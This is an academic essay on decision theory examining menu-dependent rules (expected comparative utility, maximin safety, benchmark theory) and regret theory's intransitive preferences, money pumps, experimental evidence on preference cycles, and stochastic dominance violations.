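Suppose two states are equally likely and A, B and C now have the utilities below. The last three columns give the scores on three menus.

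| Act | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility | A and B only | With C | With a copy of B instead of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | −0.5 | **−0.5** | **−0.5** |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | **+0.5** | −1.95 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 4.9 | 2.45 | – | −5.05 | – |

When only A and B are available, the person should choose B. C is worse than B in both states, but adding it cuts B's lead in state 2 from 5 to 0.1 because C is nearly as good there. A's lead in state 1 stays at 4 because B is still the runner-up. The person should therefore switch to A, although B still has the higher expected utility. C would have this effect with any utility between 2 and 5 in state 2.

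Adding an exact copy of B lowers B's score slightly more than adding the dominated option does. The two copies tie in state 2, so neither has a lead, and each scores −2. Under the rule, someone who would choose B over A should choose A once the copy is added.

Robert acknowledges the problem with dominated options and gives an example from an anonymous reviewer. One act yields 1,000 with a probability of 0.1 per cent and 1 otherwise, and a second yields 0 and 2 in the same states. The first act's expected utility is higher by 0.001, and the theory ranks it higher. If a third act is added that yields 900 and 0, which is worse than the first act in both states, the theory ranks the second act highest.

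### How finely to divide the options

This matters because copies are common. A person can carry out almost any act in several ways that make no difference to them, such as paying for a ticket with one banknote or another. Whether B has a copy can depend on how finely someone describes B.

The philosopher Paul Bartha put a case of this kind to Robert. A person must press either a green button, which yields 12, 6 or 6 in three equally likely states, or a red one, which yields 3, 12 or 12. Red scores +1 and green −1. Now suppose the list of options separates pressing red with the right index finger from pressing it with the left, and using the left yields 11 instead of 12 in the second state. Green still scores −1, but red scores about −2.7 with the right finger and −3.3 with the left, so the person should now press green instead of red.

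Robert replies that the list should separate the ways of pressing both buttons by the finger used. Following the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, Robert takes an option to be a set of acts that a person could intentionally perform together at a given time, and to which no further act could be added. The two ways of pressing green then score −4 each, the scores for red stay the same, and red is again the better choice.

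This restores the ranking, but by removing most of what distinguishes the theory from expected utility. Each way of pressing green now has a twin, so neither has a lead. The only lead left is the right finger's advantage of 1 over the left in a single state. If every option has an exact twin, all the leads are zero and the theory ranks acts by expected utility alone.

The same thing happens in the walk example, where the theory permitted only the two extreme outfits. If the walker can set off with either foot, and it makes no difference which, each outfit becomes two options. All ten options then score −4, so the compromise outfits are as good as the extremes. The choice depends on who draws up the list of options if the list is coarse, and dividing the options finely enough can remove the theory's distinctive advice.

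Listing the options more finely also doesn't help when they really are lopsided. In Bartha's version of the story, an assassin is choosing between poison and a dagger, then notices a second, slightly larger dagger that would be awkward in one of three possible places. The utilities are the same as for the buttons. The assassin still prefers the first dagger to everything else, but under the theory should now use the poison. Bartha called this absurd. Robert grants that it is counterintuitive but defends it by appealing to the arguments for the theory as a whole.

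### The arguments from Gandalf and from the long run

Robert relies on what he calls Gandalf's principle, which comes from the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*. In Tolkien's story, Frodo wishes that his troubles had not come in his lifetime, and the wizard Gandalf replies that people have only to decide "what to do with the time that is given us". Wedgwood takes the "time" to be the actual state of the world, which nobody can choose. To decide what to do, a person needs to know only how much better or worse each option is than the others in that state, not whether the state itself is pleasant or nasty.

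Robert combines this with a claim about choices whose results are certain. Suppose an option yields 100 and each alternative yields −100. Passing it over would yield 200 less, but only 1 less if the alternatives yielded 99. Robert concludes that the option is more worthy of choice in the first case, and that its lead over the next best option measures how worthy it is. The option's ordinary regret is zero in both cases, so ordinary regret cannot distinguish an option that a person must take from one of several equally good options. The theory averages Robert's measure across the states.

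But Gandalf's principle doesn't favour this theory over expected utility. Wedgwood points out that causal decision theory, a form of expected utility theory, already respects the principle, because only the differences between options within each state affect its ranking. The case for Robert's theory therefore depends on the lead. When the results are certain, counting the lead never changes which option ranks first, so such examples cannot show that the lead should decide a choice under risk. An option's lead is what a person would lose if someone removed that option from the menu. A person would lose nothing if someone removed one of two copies of B, but that is no reason to give up both copies and take A.

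By the law of large numbers, someone who faces the same kind of choice many times and always takes the act with the highest expected comparative utility will almost certainly accumulate the most comparative utility. This long-run argument supports the theory only if people should want to accumulate comparative utility rather than utility. Robert argues for that premise separately and conjectures that in long sequences the two rules always give the same advice.

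The conjecture is false. If a person chooses from A, B and C ten thousand times, with the states drawn afresh each time, the theory recommends A every time and expected utility recommends B. Always choosing A yields about 50,000 units of utility, and always choosing B yields about 55,000. A gives a higher comparative utility, about −5,000 against −19,500, but it is hard to see why anyone should give up 5,000 units of what they want for that.

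### Preferring one act and choosing another

Robert responds to the problem of irrelevant alternatives by separating preference from choice. In Robert's view, rational preferences follow expected utility, so they don't depend on what else is available. But a person should choose the option most *worthy* of choice, and how worthy an option is does depend on the alternatives. On this account, someone facing A, B and C rationally prefers B to A but ought to choose A.

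This separation causes a problem when people can choose between menus. Robert values a menu by the highest expected utility on it, so the menu of A and B and the menu of A, B and C are both worth 5.5, the value of B. But a person who follows the theory takes A from the larger menu, and A is worth only 5. By this valuation, they should pay nothing to have C removed, although removing it would raise their expected utility by half a unit.

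Robert also considers Douglas Lackey's worry that people could invent options to manipulate a decision. The proposed remedy is to ignore any outcome whose probability is very close to zero. That would stop a decoy that depends on a remote possibility, but not C, which depends on a state with a probability of one half.

### Keeping clear of the worst

A dominated option can also count in favour of the act that dominates it. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, define the safety of an act in a state as its utility minus the *lowest* utility of any available act in that state. Under their rule, a person chooses the act with the largest minimum safety across states.

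In one example, hunters are running from a bear that will catch the slowest of them. The road around the next bend may be wet or dry, and the table shows how far a hunter would get with each way of running.

| Act | Wet road | Dry road | Smallest safety without jogging | Smallest safety with jogging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hustle | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Jog | 2 | 2 | – | 0 |

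Hustling is faster than jogging on either road. Without jogging on the menu, sprinting and hustling tie, because each is the slower of the two on one kind of road. When jogging is added, hustling is never the slowest, so the hunter should hustle. In another example, a dominated act reverses a strict preference instead of breaking a tie.

Gulko and Leung offer the rule partly as an account of the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles. In an experiment they cite, 36 per cent of people took a good pen over $6 in cash. When another group could also choose an ugly pen, 46 per cent took the good one. Gulko and Leung also defend the rule as a way people ought to choose. They derive it by changing one of Stoye's axioms for minimax regret. Under Stoye's axiom, the ranking doesn't change when new acts are added that are never strictly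 the best in any state. Their version applies instead to new acts that are never strictly the worst.

The inferior option C counts for B under maximin safety and against B under expected comparative utility. Under maximin safety, A and B tie at 0 without C. With C available, B's smallest safety rises to 5 and A's stays at 0, so by this rule the person should choose B. These opposite effects make it doubtful that C is a reason for or against choosing B.

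The bear story makes safety look sensible because the hunter needs somebody else to be slower. The hunter is protected only if another person actually jogs, so an option to jog that nobody takes gives no protection. Someone choosing alone among A, B and C has no rival who ends up with C. If being slowest means being eaten, the utilities should already include that.

### When the act is evidence about the state

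Wedgwood's own rule, benchmark theory, is for cases in which an act gives evidence about the state without affecting it. In one such case, from the philosopher Andy Egan, a person can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 if the person is not a psychopath and −90 if they are, because they would die too. Not pressing is worth 0 either way. The person is almost certain that only a psychopath would press.

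Causal decision theory uses the person's present probability of being a psychopath, so they should press if it is below 10 per cent. Wedgwood finds this irrational, because in pressing they could be almost certain that they were killing themselves. Benchmark theory instead uses the probability of each state given the act, and compares the act with the average utility on the menu:

score(a) = Σ p(s | a) · [u(a, s) − average(s)].

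Pressing the button almost guarantees the state in which pressing is 45 below the average, while not pressing almost guarantees the state in which not pressing is 5 below, so the person should not press it.

If the act is not evidence about the state, the average cancels when acts are compared, just as the best utility did for ordinary expected regret. Benchmark theory then agrees with expected utility, and B is still chosen when C is added. When the act is evidence about the state, an extra option can change the choice. The blog post *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* adds an act X to Egan's case, worth −210 to a psychopath and −10 to anyone else. X is worse than both other acts in both states, but it lowers the average in the psychopath state to −100. Pressing is then 10 above average in that state, while not pressing is exactly average in the other. Under benchmark theory,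 adding X means the person should now press the button, and almost certainly die.

Wedgwood anticipated this kind of trouble. A person could always do dreadful things, such as giving all their money to the politician they most despise, and Wedgwood thinks that merely having these options should make no difference. He says that a person should discard any option that they are virtually certain not to choose, or that another option dominates, before working out the average.

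The blog post replies that benchmark theory can itself favour a dominated act. A person and their twin each press a red button, a green button or neither, and the person expects the twin to make the same choice. The person's payoffs in dollars are as follows:

| Person's act | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 30 | 200 |
| Green | 55 | 0 | 40 |
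| Neither | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The averages are 40, 30 and 100. Given that the twin does the same, red scores −35, green −30 and neither −40, so green wins, even though pressing neither button yields more than green whatever the twin does. Discarding green beforehand avoids this result, but the scoring doesn't justify that step. Wedgwood's justification is that a dominated act loses a head-to-head comparison with the act that dominates it, whatever the benchmark and the probabilities.

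A harder case adds a state of negligible probability in which X is the best act. X is then no longer dominated, so filtering out dominated acts does not remove it, and including X still reverses the choice about the button. The post credits this case to Rachael Briggs's *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010).

### Whether the defences of menu dependence reach this far

Wedgwood rejects independence of irrelevant alternatives as a general requirement. He argues that a choice between two options and a choice among three are different situations, and nobody is ever in both, so a person can rank the options afresh each time. The blog post accepts this but objects that benchmark theory lets extra options matter in particular cases where they clearly shouldn't. Wedgwood concedes much of this by using a filter that keeps dominated options from having any influence.

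The other defences give C even less of a role. Adding C leaves the best attainable utility at 10 in state 1 and 5 in state 2, so A's regrets are still 0 and 5 and B's are still 4 and 0. Someone who wants to limit their biggest mistake therefore has nothing new to consider. C also doesn't matter to someone who is unsure of the probabilities, because no probabilities favour it over B. Manski's view that only the actual menu counts permits choosing A, which no other act dominates, but it also permits B and gives C no role in deciding between them.

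A person might still want their choice to beat the alternatives by a wide margin. C would then narrow B's lead in state 2 by yielding 4.9 there, although B still yields 5. If they would enjoy the 5 less because the margin was small, B's utility should include that loss of enjoyment. If they would enjoy it just as much, they have no reason to give up B, and the principle that dominated options don't matter should override the rule.

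## Three bets preferred in a circle

In its original form, regret theory compares only two acts at a time, so a third act cannot affect the comparison between them. But the resulting preferences may form a cycle, in which a first act is preferred to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

Bets X, Y and Z pay utilities of (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) in three equally likely states. For each pair of bets, the table shows how much better or worse the first bet does in each state, and how much counts for and against it if a person squares the differences.

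| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X with Y | −1 | −1 | +2 | 4 | 2 |
| Y with Z | −1 | +2 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Z with X | +2 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

This person prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which violates transitivity.

Someone who prefers whichever act is more likely to do better can choose using only the signs in the table. The first bet in each row does worse in two states out of three, so this person prefers Y to X, X to Z and Z to Y, which reverses the earlier circle. Majority voting can also produce a circle. Three voters who each cared about only one state, a different one for each voter, would rank the bets Z, Y, X; Y, X, Z; and X, Z, Y. Each bet would lose to another by two votes to one.

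### Why the comparisons do not fit together

Each comparison pairs the outcomes differently. In the state where X pays 2, Y pays 0 and Z pays 1, so X's payoff counts as an advantage of 2 over Y but only 1 over Z. X therefore has no fixed value across comparisons. Expected utility gives each bet a single number, so preferences that follow it cannot form a circle.

The different pairings do no harm if Q is proportional to the difference, because one advantage of 2 then exactly offsets two shortfalls of 1. More generally, let the three payoffs be 0, a and a + b, arranged in the same pattern. Every comparison around the circle then sets Q(a + b) against Q(a) + Q(b). To avoid all such circles, a person needs

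Q(a + b) = Q(a) + Q(b) for all positive a and b.

The only increasing functions with this property are proportional to x, and they turn regret theory into expected utility theory.

Bikhchandani and Segal prove that if someone who follows regret theory has one circle of preferences, they also have circles among acts as similar as you like to any given act. Suppose three acts share an outcome with a probability of 99 per cent and follow the pattern of X, Y and Z in the remaining 1 per cent. The shared outcome does not affect any comparison between them, so the preferences still form a circle.

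### No transitive version

Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) proved in *Transitive regret* that replacing the weighted sum with another way of combining regrets cannot make the preferences transitive unless they are expected utility preferences. Their proof covers any rule that measures the regret or rejoicing in each state and evaluates the whole list of these measures, with their probabilities, in a way that favours less regret and more rejoicing.

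Comparing bet X with bet Y gives a list of three equally likely entries: getting 0 instead of 1, getting 1 instead of 2, and getting 2 instead of 0. Comparing Y with Z gives the same list in a different order, and so does comparing Z with X. However the person evaluates the list, they must reach the same verdict all three times. If that verdict is a strict preference, the three preferences form a circle, so transitivity requires the person to be indifferent.

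The same reasoning applies whenever one act reshuffles another's payoffs among equally likely states. Repeating the reshuffling eventually returns the payoffs to their original states, and every step produces the same list. Transitivity therefore requires equivalence when states are equally likely, and assuming continuity extends the result to other probabilities.

One short route from there to expected utility uses the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, there is no regret in that state, whatever the outcome is. So if two lotteries F and G are each mixed half and half with a third lottery H, a person's preference between the mixtures cannot depend on H. Suppose they prefer the mixture containing G. If H is F, they prefer an even mixture of F and G to F. If H is G, they prefer G to that even mixture. By transitivity, they then prefer G to F. This rules out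 preferring F to G while preferring the mixture containing G, as the independence axiom requires. A similar argument covers other proportions, and a transitive, continuous ranking that satisfies the independence axiom is an expected utility ranking.

Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, pointed out that the first step of the published proof, as stated, did not require preferences to be complete, meaning that a person can compare any two acts. In one of their counterexamples, a person never finds any act at least as good as any other. These preferences contain no circles but violate equivalence. Bikhchandani and Segal, in *Errata*, added the missing assumption. They also conceded that the form of continuity they had used already implied equivalence, so the first step had assumed its own conclusion. Bikhchandani and Segal (2024), in *Continuity and Monotonicity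 of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence*, then derived equivalence from a weaker form of continuity. The theorem therefore stands, and Chang and Liu's examples do little to defend regret-based choice, because someone who can hardly compare any acts gets no guidance from regret.

The theorem does not apply to a person who stops comparing acts state by state. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, imagine a gambler who loses at roulette and wishes they had played craps. The gambler probably never saw the dice, so the regret concerns the whole game of craps and not a particular roll. Preferences based on this kind of regret can be transitive without being expected utility preferences. But they do not address the original concern, which was to do better in the actual state than the alternative would have done.

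### The money pump

If the circle is unavoidable, is it also harmful? The traditional argument that it is involves a trader who charges a fee for each swap. Suppose that someone who squares the differences holds Y, and that a fee reduces the payoff in every state by f. They will pay to exchange Y for X as long as

(2 − f)² > 2(1 + f)²,

which is true if f is below about 0.24. The trader charges 0.2 and makes three offers.

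| Offer | Gives up | Receives | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | X | 0.2 |
| 2 | X | Z | 0.4 |
| 3 | Z | Y | 0.6 |

The person prefers each new bet to the one they hold, even after the fee. After three swaps they have Y again but are 0.6 worse off in every state. After ten swaps the fees total 2, the most any of the bets can pay.

The rule that prefers the act more likely to do better is even easier to exploit. Each swap leaves someone who follows it better off by 1 in two of the three states, so they will pay any fee below 1 to make it. At 0.9 per swap, going round the circle once costs them 2.7.

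Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) report that most theorists consider it irrational to violate transitivity, though they name several who disagree, including Peter Fishburn.

### Choosing from all three

Loomes and Sugden replied that someone who knows the trader has all three bets is choosing among X, Y and Z together, and that pairwise preferences, which hold when only two bets are available, don't settle that choice. In 1987 they showed that under their extension of regret theory to larger menus, a person with circular pairwise preferences does not keep trading forever and cannot be bankrupted this way.

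Suppose each bet is scored by adding up its results against the other two. X beats Y by 2 and loses to Z by 2, for a total of 0, and Y and Z also total 0. Because all three bets tie, someone holding Y has no reason to pay for a swap.

The extension lets the person choose from all three bets, but it makes the choice depend on the menu, as minimax regret does. Whichever bet they take from the three, they prefer another in a pairwise comparison. If they take X, for example, withdrawing Y should make them switch to Z. Anyone whose strict pairwise preferences run in a circle must therefore violate independence of irrelevant alternatives when they choose from the whole set.

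The pump may not need a larger menu anyway. The trader can make one offer at a time and say nothing about the next.

### Foresight and a persistent trader

In *Non-transitive Choice*, Humphrey (1998) mentions another common reply, that people with circular preferences would recognise the trader's scheme and refuse to take part. Suppose the person knows that the three offers are coming and that the trader will leave at the first refusal. They can reason backwards from the last offer, where they would swap Z for Y. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with Y, and they prefer to keep X. So they accept the first offer and refuse the second, having paid one fee for a bet they prefer to the one they started with.

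In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) grants that foresight blocks the standard pump but argues that other versions work. In one, from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, the trader still makes three offers but comes back even after a refusal, each time offering the bet that the person prefers to the one they hold.

At the last offer, the person will swap whichever bet they hold. Suppose they hold X at the second offer. If they refuse, they will swap at the last offer and end with Z. If they accept, they will swap again at the last offer and end with Y, which they prefer to Z, so they accept. At the first offer they hold Y. If they refuse, they will accept the other two offers and end with Z. If they accept, they will end with Y, so they accept this offer too. They foresee all of this and still pay 0.6 to end with the bet they started with.

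This objection is much more serious than the original pump, because the person isn't ignorant of anything. They could still escape by treating the whole series as one menu of plans. Accepting every swap leaves them with Y minus 0.6, which is worse in every state than refusing every swap, so no sensible rule for larger menus would select it. But they would then have to stick to a plan and refuse the last swap, even though they would prefer to make it at that point. Gustafsson argues against this "resolute" way of choosing. He also argues that people who maximise expected utility and use foresight avoid exploitation even in an infinite series of trades.

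A regret theorist can also reply that someone who gave up Y for X may go on comparing their position with what Y would have paid. When the trader offers Z, they then have three bets to consider instead of two, and by the adding-up method X and Z tie, so they won't pay for the swap. This stops the pump, but it lets a choice depend on options that are no longer available. Two people who hold the same bet and receive the same offer could then have reason to choose differently, solely because of what each had held before.

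### Choosing one thing and rejecting another

Loomes and Sugden defended circular preferences against the objection that they can be exploited, and in their 1982 paper they also argued that transitivity isn't a reasonable requirement for someone who cares about regret. On their reading, to prefer X to Y is to prefer choosing X and rejecting Y to choosing Y and rejecting X, rather than to prefer having X to having Y. Choosing X and rejecting Z is different from choosing X and rejecting Y, since a payoff of 2 feels different when the rejected bet would have paid 0 than when it would have paid 1. The three comparisons involve six combinations of a chosen and a rejected bet, and no combination appears twice, so no common item links the preferences into a circle.

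The argument is strongest for a person who actually feels regret. For them, getting 2 may be a better experience when they know the alternative was 0 than when they know it was 1.

But the stated utilities of X, Y and Z already include any such feelings, so squaring the differences would count them twice. Someone who has no such feelings, and only wants to avoid large shortfalls, doesn't get six different experiences from three bets. They can still insist that the comparison itself matters to them, but then the argument only restates their rejection of transitivity, without showing that transitivity misdescribes what they care about. The persistent trader gives them a reason to reconsider that rejection.

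### Circles in the laboratory

The first evidence that people have preferences like these came from a puzzle about how they price bets. People often put a higher price on a long shot with a large prize than on a safer bet with a smaller one, yet pick the safer bet when choosing between the two. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Preference Reversal*, argued that consistent but intransitive preferences could explain this. Someone who prefers the long shot to a certain £4, £4 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot will price the long shot above £4 and the safer bet below £4.

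The rival explanation was that people think differently when they set prices. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, therefore asked only for choices between two options. Each of 200 people answered 20 questions, 15 of which covered five sets of three options. Everyone held a sealed envelope containing a number from 1 to 100, and at the end they rolled a die to select one question to play for money. In one set the prizes were as follows:

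| Option | Numbers 1–30 | Numbers 31–60 | Numbers 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| Safer bet | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| Sure sum | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Aversion to large regrets permits a circle in only one direction, with the safer bet preferred to the long shot, the sure sum to the safer bet, and the long shot to the sure sum. Suppose someone's utility for a prize is the number of pounds raised to the power 0.8, and they square the differences in utility between the bets' outcomes. Weighted by probability, the safer bet beats the long shot by 8.4 to 7.0, the sure sum beats the safer bet by 3.7 to 3.0, and the long shot beats the sure sum by 15.0 to 6.4. The long shot wins the last comparison because squaring gives so much weight to the gap between £18 and £4.

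Of the 100 people who faced this set, 16 chose in the predicted circle and 2 in the opposite one. The predicted circle was more common in all ten sets, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Overall, 98 people had circles only in the predicted direction, 19 had them only in the other, 11 had both, and 72 had none. Random mistakes would have produced about as many circles in each direction.

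The results also count against the idea that people prefer whichever bet is more likely to do better. In six of the ten sets of bets, someone who always chose that way would have preferences that form a circle in the opposite direction to the one predicted by aversion to large regrets. Of the 600 responses to those six sets, only 13 show that circle, while 118 show the one that regret aversion predicts.

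### Whether the display produces the circles

Humphrey discusses how the experimenters' tables might have caused the pattern. The £8 appeared in two columns in the choice between the long shot and the safer bet, but in only one in the choice between the safer bet and the sure sum. People tend to give an event more weight when it is split across two columns, so the safer bet may have looked better in the first choice than in the second. That would push people towards two of the three choices in the circle even if regret played no part.

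The economist David Harless raised the other possibility, that the table's columns may lead people to compare what each option pays in the same state. This comparison is harder to see when each option has its own strip with the winning numbers marked on it.

Humphrey reports that Starmer and Sugden repeated the experiment to separate these explanations. When they split the £8 in the same way throughout, the share of people choosing in the predicted circle changed little, from 12.2 to 11.1 per cent. Using separate strips lowered it to around 9 per cent. Starmer and Sugden concluded that regret explained the circles but that its influence depended on the display. Humphrey doubted this because each display had been seen by a different group, and the groups had chosen differently even on identical questions.

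He therefore gave all the versions to the same 80 people, mostly social science undergraduates, and used strips throughout. Between 7.5 and 17.5 per cent chose in the predicted circle, compared with at most 2.5 per cent in the opposite one, and the difference was significant in eight of nine cases. Splitting explained some of the variation between versions but not the circles as a whole. Raising every prize by 75 per cent made no overall difference. At each prize level, people chose in the predicted circle in 31 of 240 opportunities.

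These experiments make it hard to dismiss the circular preferences as an effect of how the bets were laid out. But they don't establish whether regret is the cause, because a long shot differs from a sure sum in many other ways.

### Bets made to measure

Earlier experimenters had given everybody the same prizes, which might produce a circle for one person's utilities but not for another's. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013) first measured the utilities of 54 students in Rotterdam. Through a series of choices, they found six amounts of money for each student, starting at €20 and separated by equal steps of utility. They then used these amounts to build 14 sets of three bets for that student.

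In one set, with three equally likely states and utility measured in steps, the bets were (4, 4, 2), (2, 5, 3) and (3, 3, 4). The first beats the second by 2 in one state and loses by 1 in each of the others. The same is true of the second against the third, and of the third against the first. This is the same pattern as X, Y and Z, so even a slight aversion to large regrets should produce a circle. A preference for the bet more likely to win should produce a circle in the opposite direction.

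Neither circle was common. In the seven sets with equally likely states, on average about 3 per cent of students chose in the circle expected from large regrets, and about 7 per cent chose in the opposite one. Tossing a coin for every choice would produce one circle or the other a quarter of the time. Across all 14 sets, Baillon and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that everyone had transitive preferences and sometimes made mistakes.

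The lack of circles is awkward for regret theory because the students did seem averse to large regrets. If the theory is right, a separate set of choices reveals the shape of each person's Q, and it was convex for 35 of the 50 students in that part of the analysis. Yet even among the ten students whose Q was most clearly curved, nobody had more than 3 of the 14 predicted circles. Prospect theory, which allows for distorted probabilities but keeps preferences transitive, correctly predicted 55.9 per cent of choices in the final part. The general intransitive model predicted 49.6 per cent, no better than guessing.

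One weakness of the test is that it relies on measured utilities, so an error in one step carries over into all the later bets. When students answered some of the final questions again, they repeated their choice only 73 per cent of the time. Baillon and colleagues found that circles were no more frequent where the differences in utility were large enough to outweigh such errors.

*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) adds similar evidence from an experiment with roughly 300 people. About half violated transitivity when the analysis combined their choices and allowed for indifference, but none of them strictly preferred one option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. A violation without a strict circle can have an innocent explanation. If the options are nearly the same, a person may be unable to tell the first from the second,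 or the second from the third, and still notice the difference between the first and the third.

### From what people choose to what they should choose

None of these experiments could show by itself whether rationality requires transitivity, since people make systematic mistakes in arithmetic too. But the data do bear on some of the arguments, such as Sugden's defence of regret theory, which starts from feelings that most people recognise in themselves. The Rotterdam students' choices suggest that a person can have something like those feelings without choosing in circles, so the familiarity of regret supports circular preferences less than it might seem to.

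Bikhchandani and Segal suspect that circles reflect a lack of thought and would become rarer when the stakes are high, as in decisions about insurance or a house. They describe preferences that run in circles among similar bets but not among very different ones, although a person can have such preferences only if they combine regrets in some way other than a weighted sum. Humphrey's larger prizes didn't reduce the number of circles, but the largest was £32, far less than the price of a house.

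In 1991, Loomes and colleagues gave people a chance to check their answers, which should have removed most circles if carelessness were the only cause. They put the three questions from most sets on the same sheet, and let people read everything first and go back to change their choices. More than half still chose in the predicted circle at least once. But nobody pointed the circles out to them, so we can't tell from this experiment how many would have kept their choices after learning that they formed a circle.

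## Turning down the bet with better odds

Statewise dominance compares two bets state by state, while stochastic dominance compares only their odds. A bet that dominates another statewise also has better odds, but a bet with better odds may do worse in some states. Someone who follows regret theory or minimax regret will avoid a bet that is worse state by state, apart from some ties, but under either rule they can turn down the bet with better odds.

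### State by state

Suppose A is at least as good as B in every state and better in some state that has a positive probability. A person following regret theory prefers A if the probability-weighted sum of Q(u(A, s) − u(B, s)) is positive. Because Q(−x) = −Q(x), Q(0) must be zero. Q is also increasing, so no term in the sum is negative and at least one, from a state in which A is better, is positive. The person therefore prefers A. *Regret Theory and Salience Theory* (Herweg and Müller, 2019) also requires Q to be convex for gains, but the proof doesn't need this. It holds both for people averse to large regrets and for people averse to likely ones.

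If act A never does worse than act B, its regret is no larger than B's in any state, so its maximum regret can't be larger either, though the two maximums can tie. Let A yield 0 and 5 in two states, B yield 0 and 4, and a third act C yield 3 and 0. The maximum regret is 3 for both A and B, from the first state, and 5 for C. Minimax regret therefore permits B, even though A is just as good in the first state and better in the second.

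Manski deals with such ties by discarding dominated acts before applying any rule. He notes that expected utility requires the same step, because it ranks two acts equally when they differ only in a state of probability zero. Discarding a dominated act never changes how minimax regret chooses among the others.

### A bonus that doesn't help

Now raise every payoff of bet Y by 0.1 and call the improved bet Y+.

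| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y+ | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| X minus Y+ | −1.1 | −1.1 | +1.9 |

Y+ is certain to pay at least 0.1, while X has a two-thirds chance of doing so. The chance of getting at least 1.1 is two thirds with Y+ and one third with X, and only Y+ can pay 2.1. Y+ therefore stochastically dominates X. Yet a person who squares the differences in payoff counts 3.61 in favour of X and 2.42 against it, and so chooses X. They would choose X for any bonus below about 0.24.

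Minimax regret leads to the same choice, because the maximum regret is 1.1 for X and 1.9 for Y+. The bonus would have to exceed 0.5 to change the choice.

Someone who prefers whichever bet is more likely to do better makes the opposite mistake, on a larger scale. If X's payoffs rise by 0.9, to 0.9, 1.9 and 2.9, and Y's stay at 1, 2 and 0, Y still does better in two states out of three, by 0.1 each time. This person therefore takes Y, though its expected utility is 1 and X's is 1.9.

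These failures need at least three payoff levels. If every bet pays either 0 or 1, the states in which both win or both lose drop out of regret theory's sum, and what remains is

Q(1) · [chance that A wins − chance that B wins].

Everyone who follows the theory then takes the bet more likely to win, whatever the shape of Q. Minimax regret does not favour that bet even here, because it ignores probabilities. It is indifferent between a bet that pays 10 with a 90 per cent chance and one that pays 10 in the remaining 10 per cent of cases.

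A different curve for Q would not generally avoid the problem. Quiggin (1990), in *Stochastic Dominance in Regret Theory*, showed that violations are in general "not merely permitted but required". The three bets suggest why. Unless Q is proportional to the difference, some pair of bets arranged like X and Y has identical odds, but the person strictly prefers one of them. If Q is continuous, a small enough bonus on the other bet won't reverse that preference, so the person turns down the bet with better odds.

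Quiggin also worked out exactly which dominance principle regret theory does satisfy. It covers more pairs of bets than statewise dominance but fewer than stochastic dominance. For example, it covers a pair in which one bet pays 10 on 60 tickets out of 100 and the other pays 10 on the remaining 40. Statewise dominance doesn't rank these bets because neither is better in every state, but regret theory favors the first under any Q.

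### A choice put to ninety people

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1992), in *Are Preferences Monotonic?*, tested whether people really choose this way. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, later reused one of the choices with the payoffs tripled and in euros:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
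| L1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| L2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |
| Squared difference × probability | 14.6 for L2 | 88.2 for L1 | 34.0 for L1 | 180.0 for L2 |

Both bets have a 20 per cent chance of €30. L1 has a 62 per cent chance of at least €9, and L2 has a 58 per cent chance, so L1 has the better odds. Of the 90 people in the original experiment, 42 per cent took L2.

State 4 is the one that a regret-averse person would worry about, because L1 pays nothing there and L2 pays €30. If utility is simply the number of euros and the person squares the differences, L2 wins by 194.6 to 122.2, and state 4 supplies 180 of its total. Without that state, L1 would win easily. Dividing the whole comparison by 0.20 shows how little curvature is enough. The person takes L2 if

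Q(30) > Q(21) + 1.2 · Q(9).

Raising the differences to the power 1.1, instead of squaring them, already satisfies this.

Loomes and colleagues found clear evidence of the violations that regret theory predicts. But the same assumption about Q also predicts strict preferences between bets with identical odds, and in those choices people behaved as expected utility theory predicts. This is odd, because a concern strong enough to make someone give up better odds ought to also affect choices between equal odds, where people can act on it without sacrificing anything.

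### The number of columns

Event-splitting, the tendency to give extra weight to a payoff shown in two columns, could also explain the choice of L2. L2 shows €9 in two columns and €0 in one, while L1 shows €9 in one column and €0 in two. Someone who averaged the columns and ignored the probabilities would get €9.75 for L1 and €12 for L2, and would choose L2 without comparing the bets state by state.

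In 1993 Starmer and Sugden separated the two effects. *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (Loewenfeld, 2024) describes one of their choices, between a 45 per cent chance of 11 and a 55 per cent chance of 7. In one version, the tickets that win 11 and the tickets that win 7 don't overlap. In the other, every ticket that wins 11 on the riskier bet would have won 7 on the safer one. If a person's utility is the square root of the prize, and they square the difference in utility between the two bets on each ticket, the riskier bet scores higher when the tickets don't overlap, by 4.95 to 3.85. The safer bet scores higher when they do, by 0.70 to 0.20.

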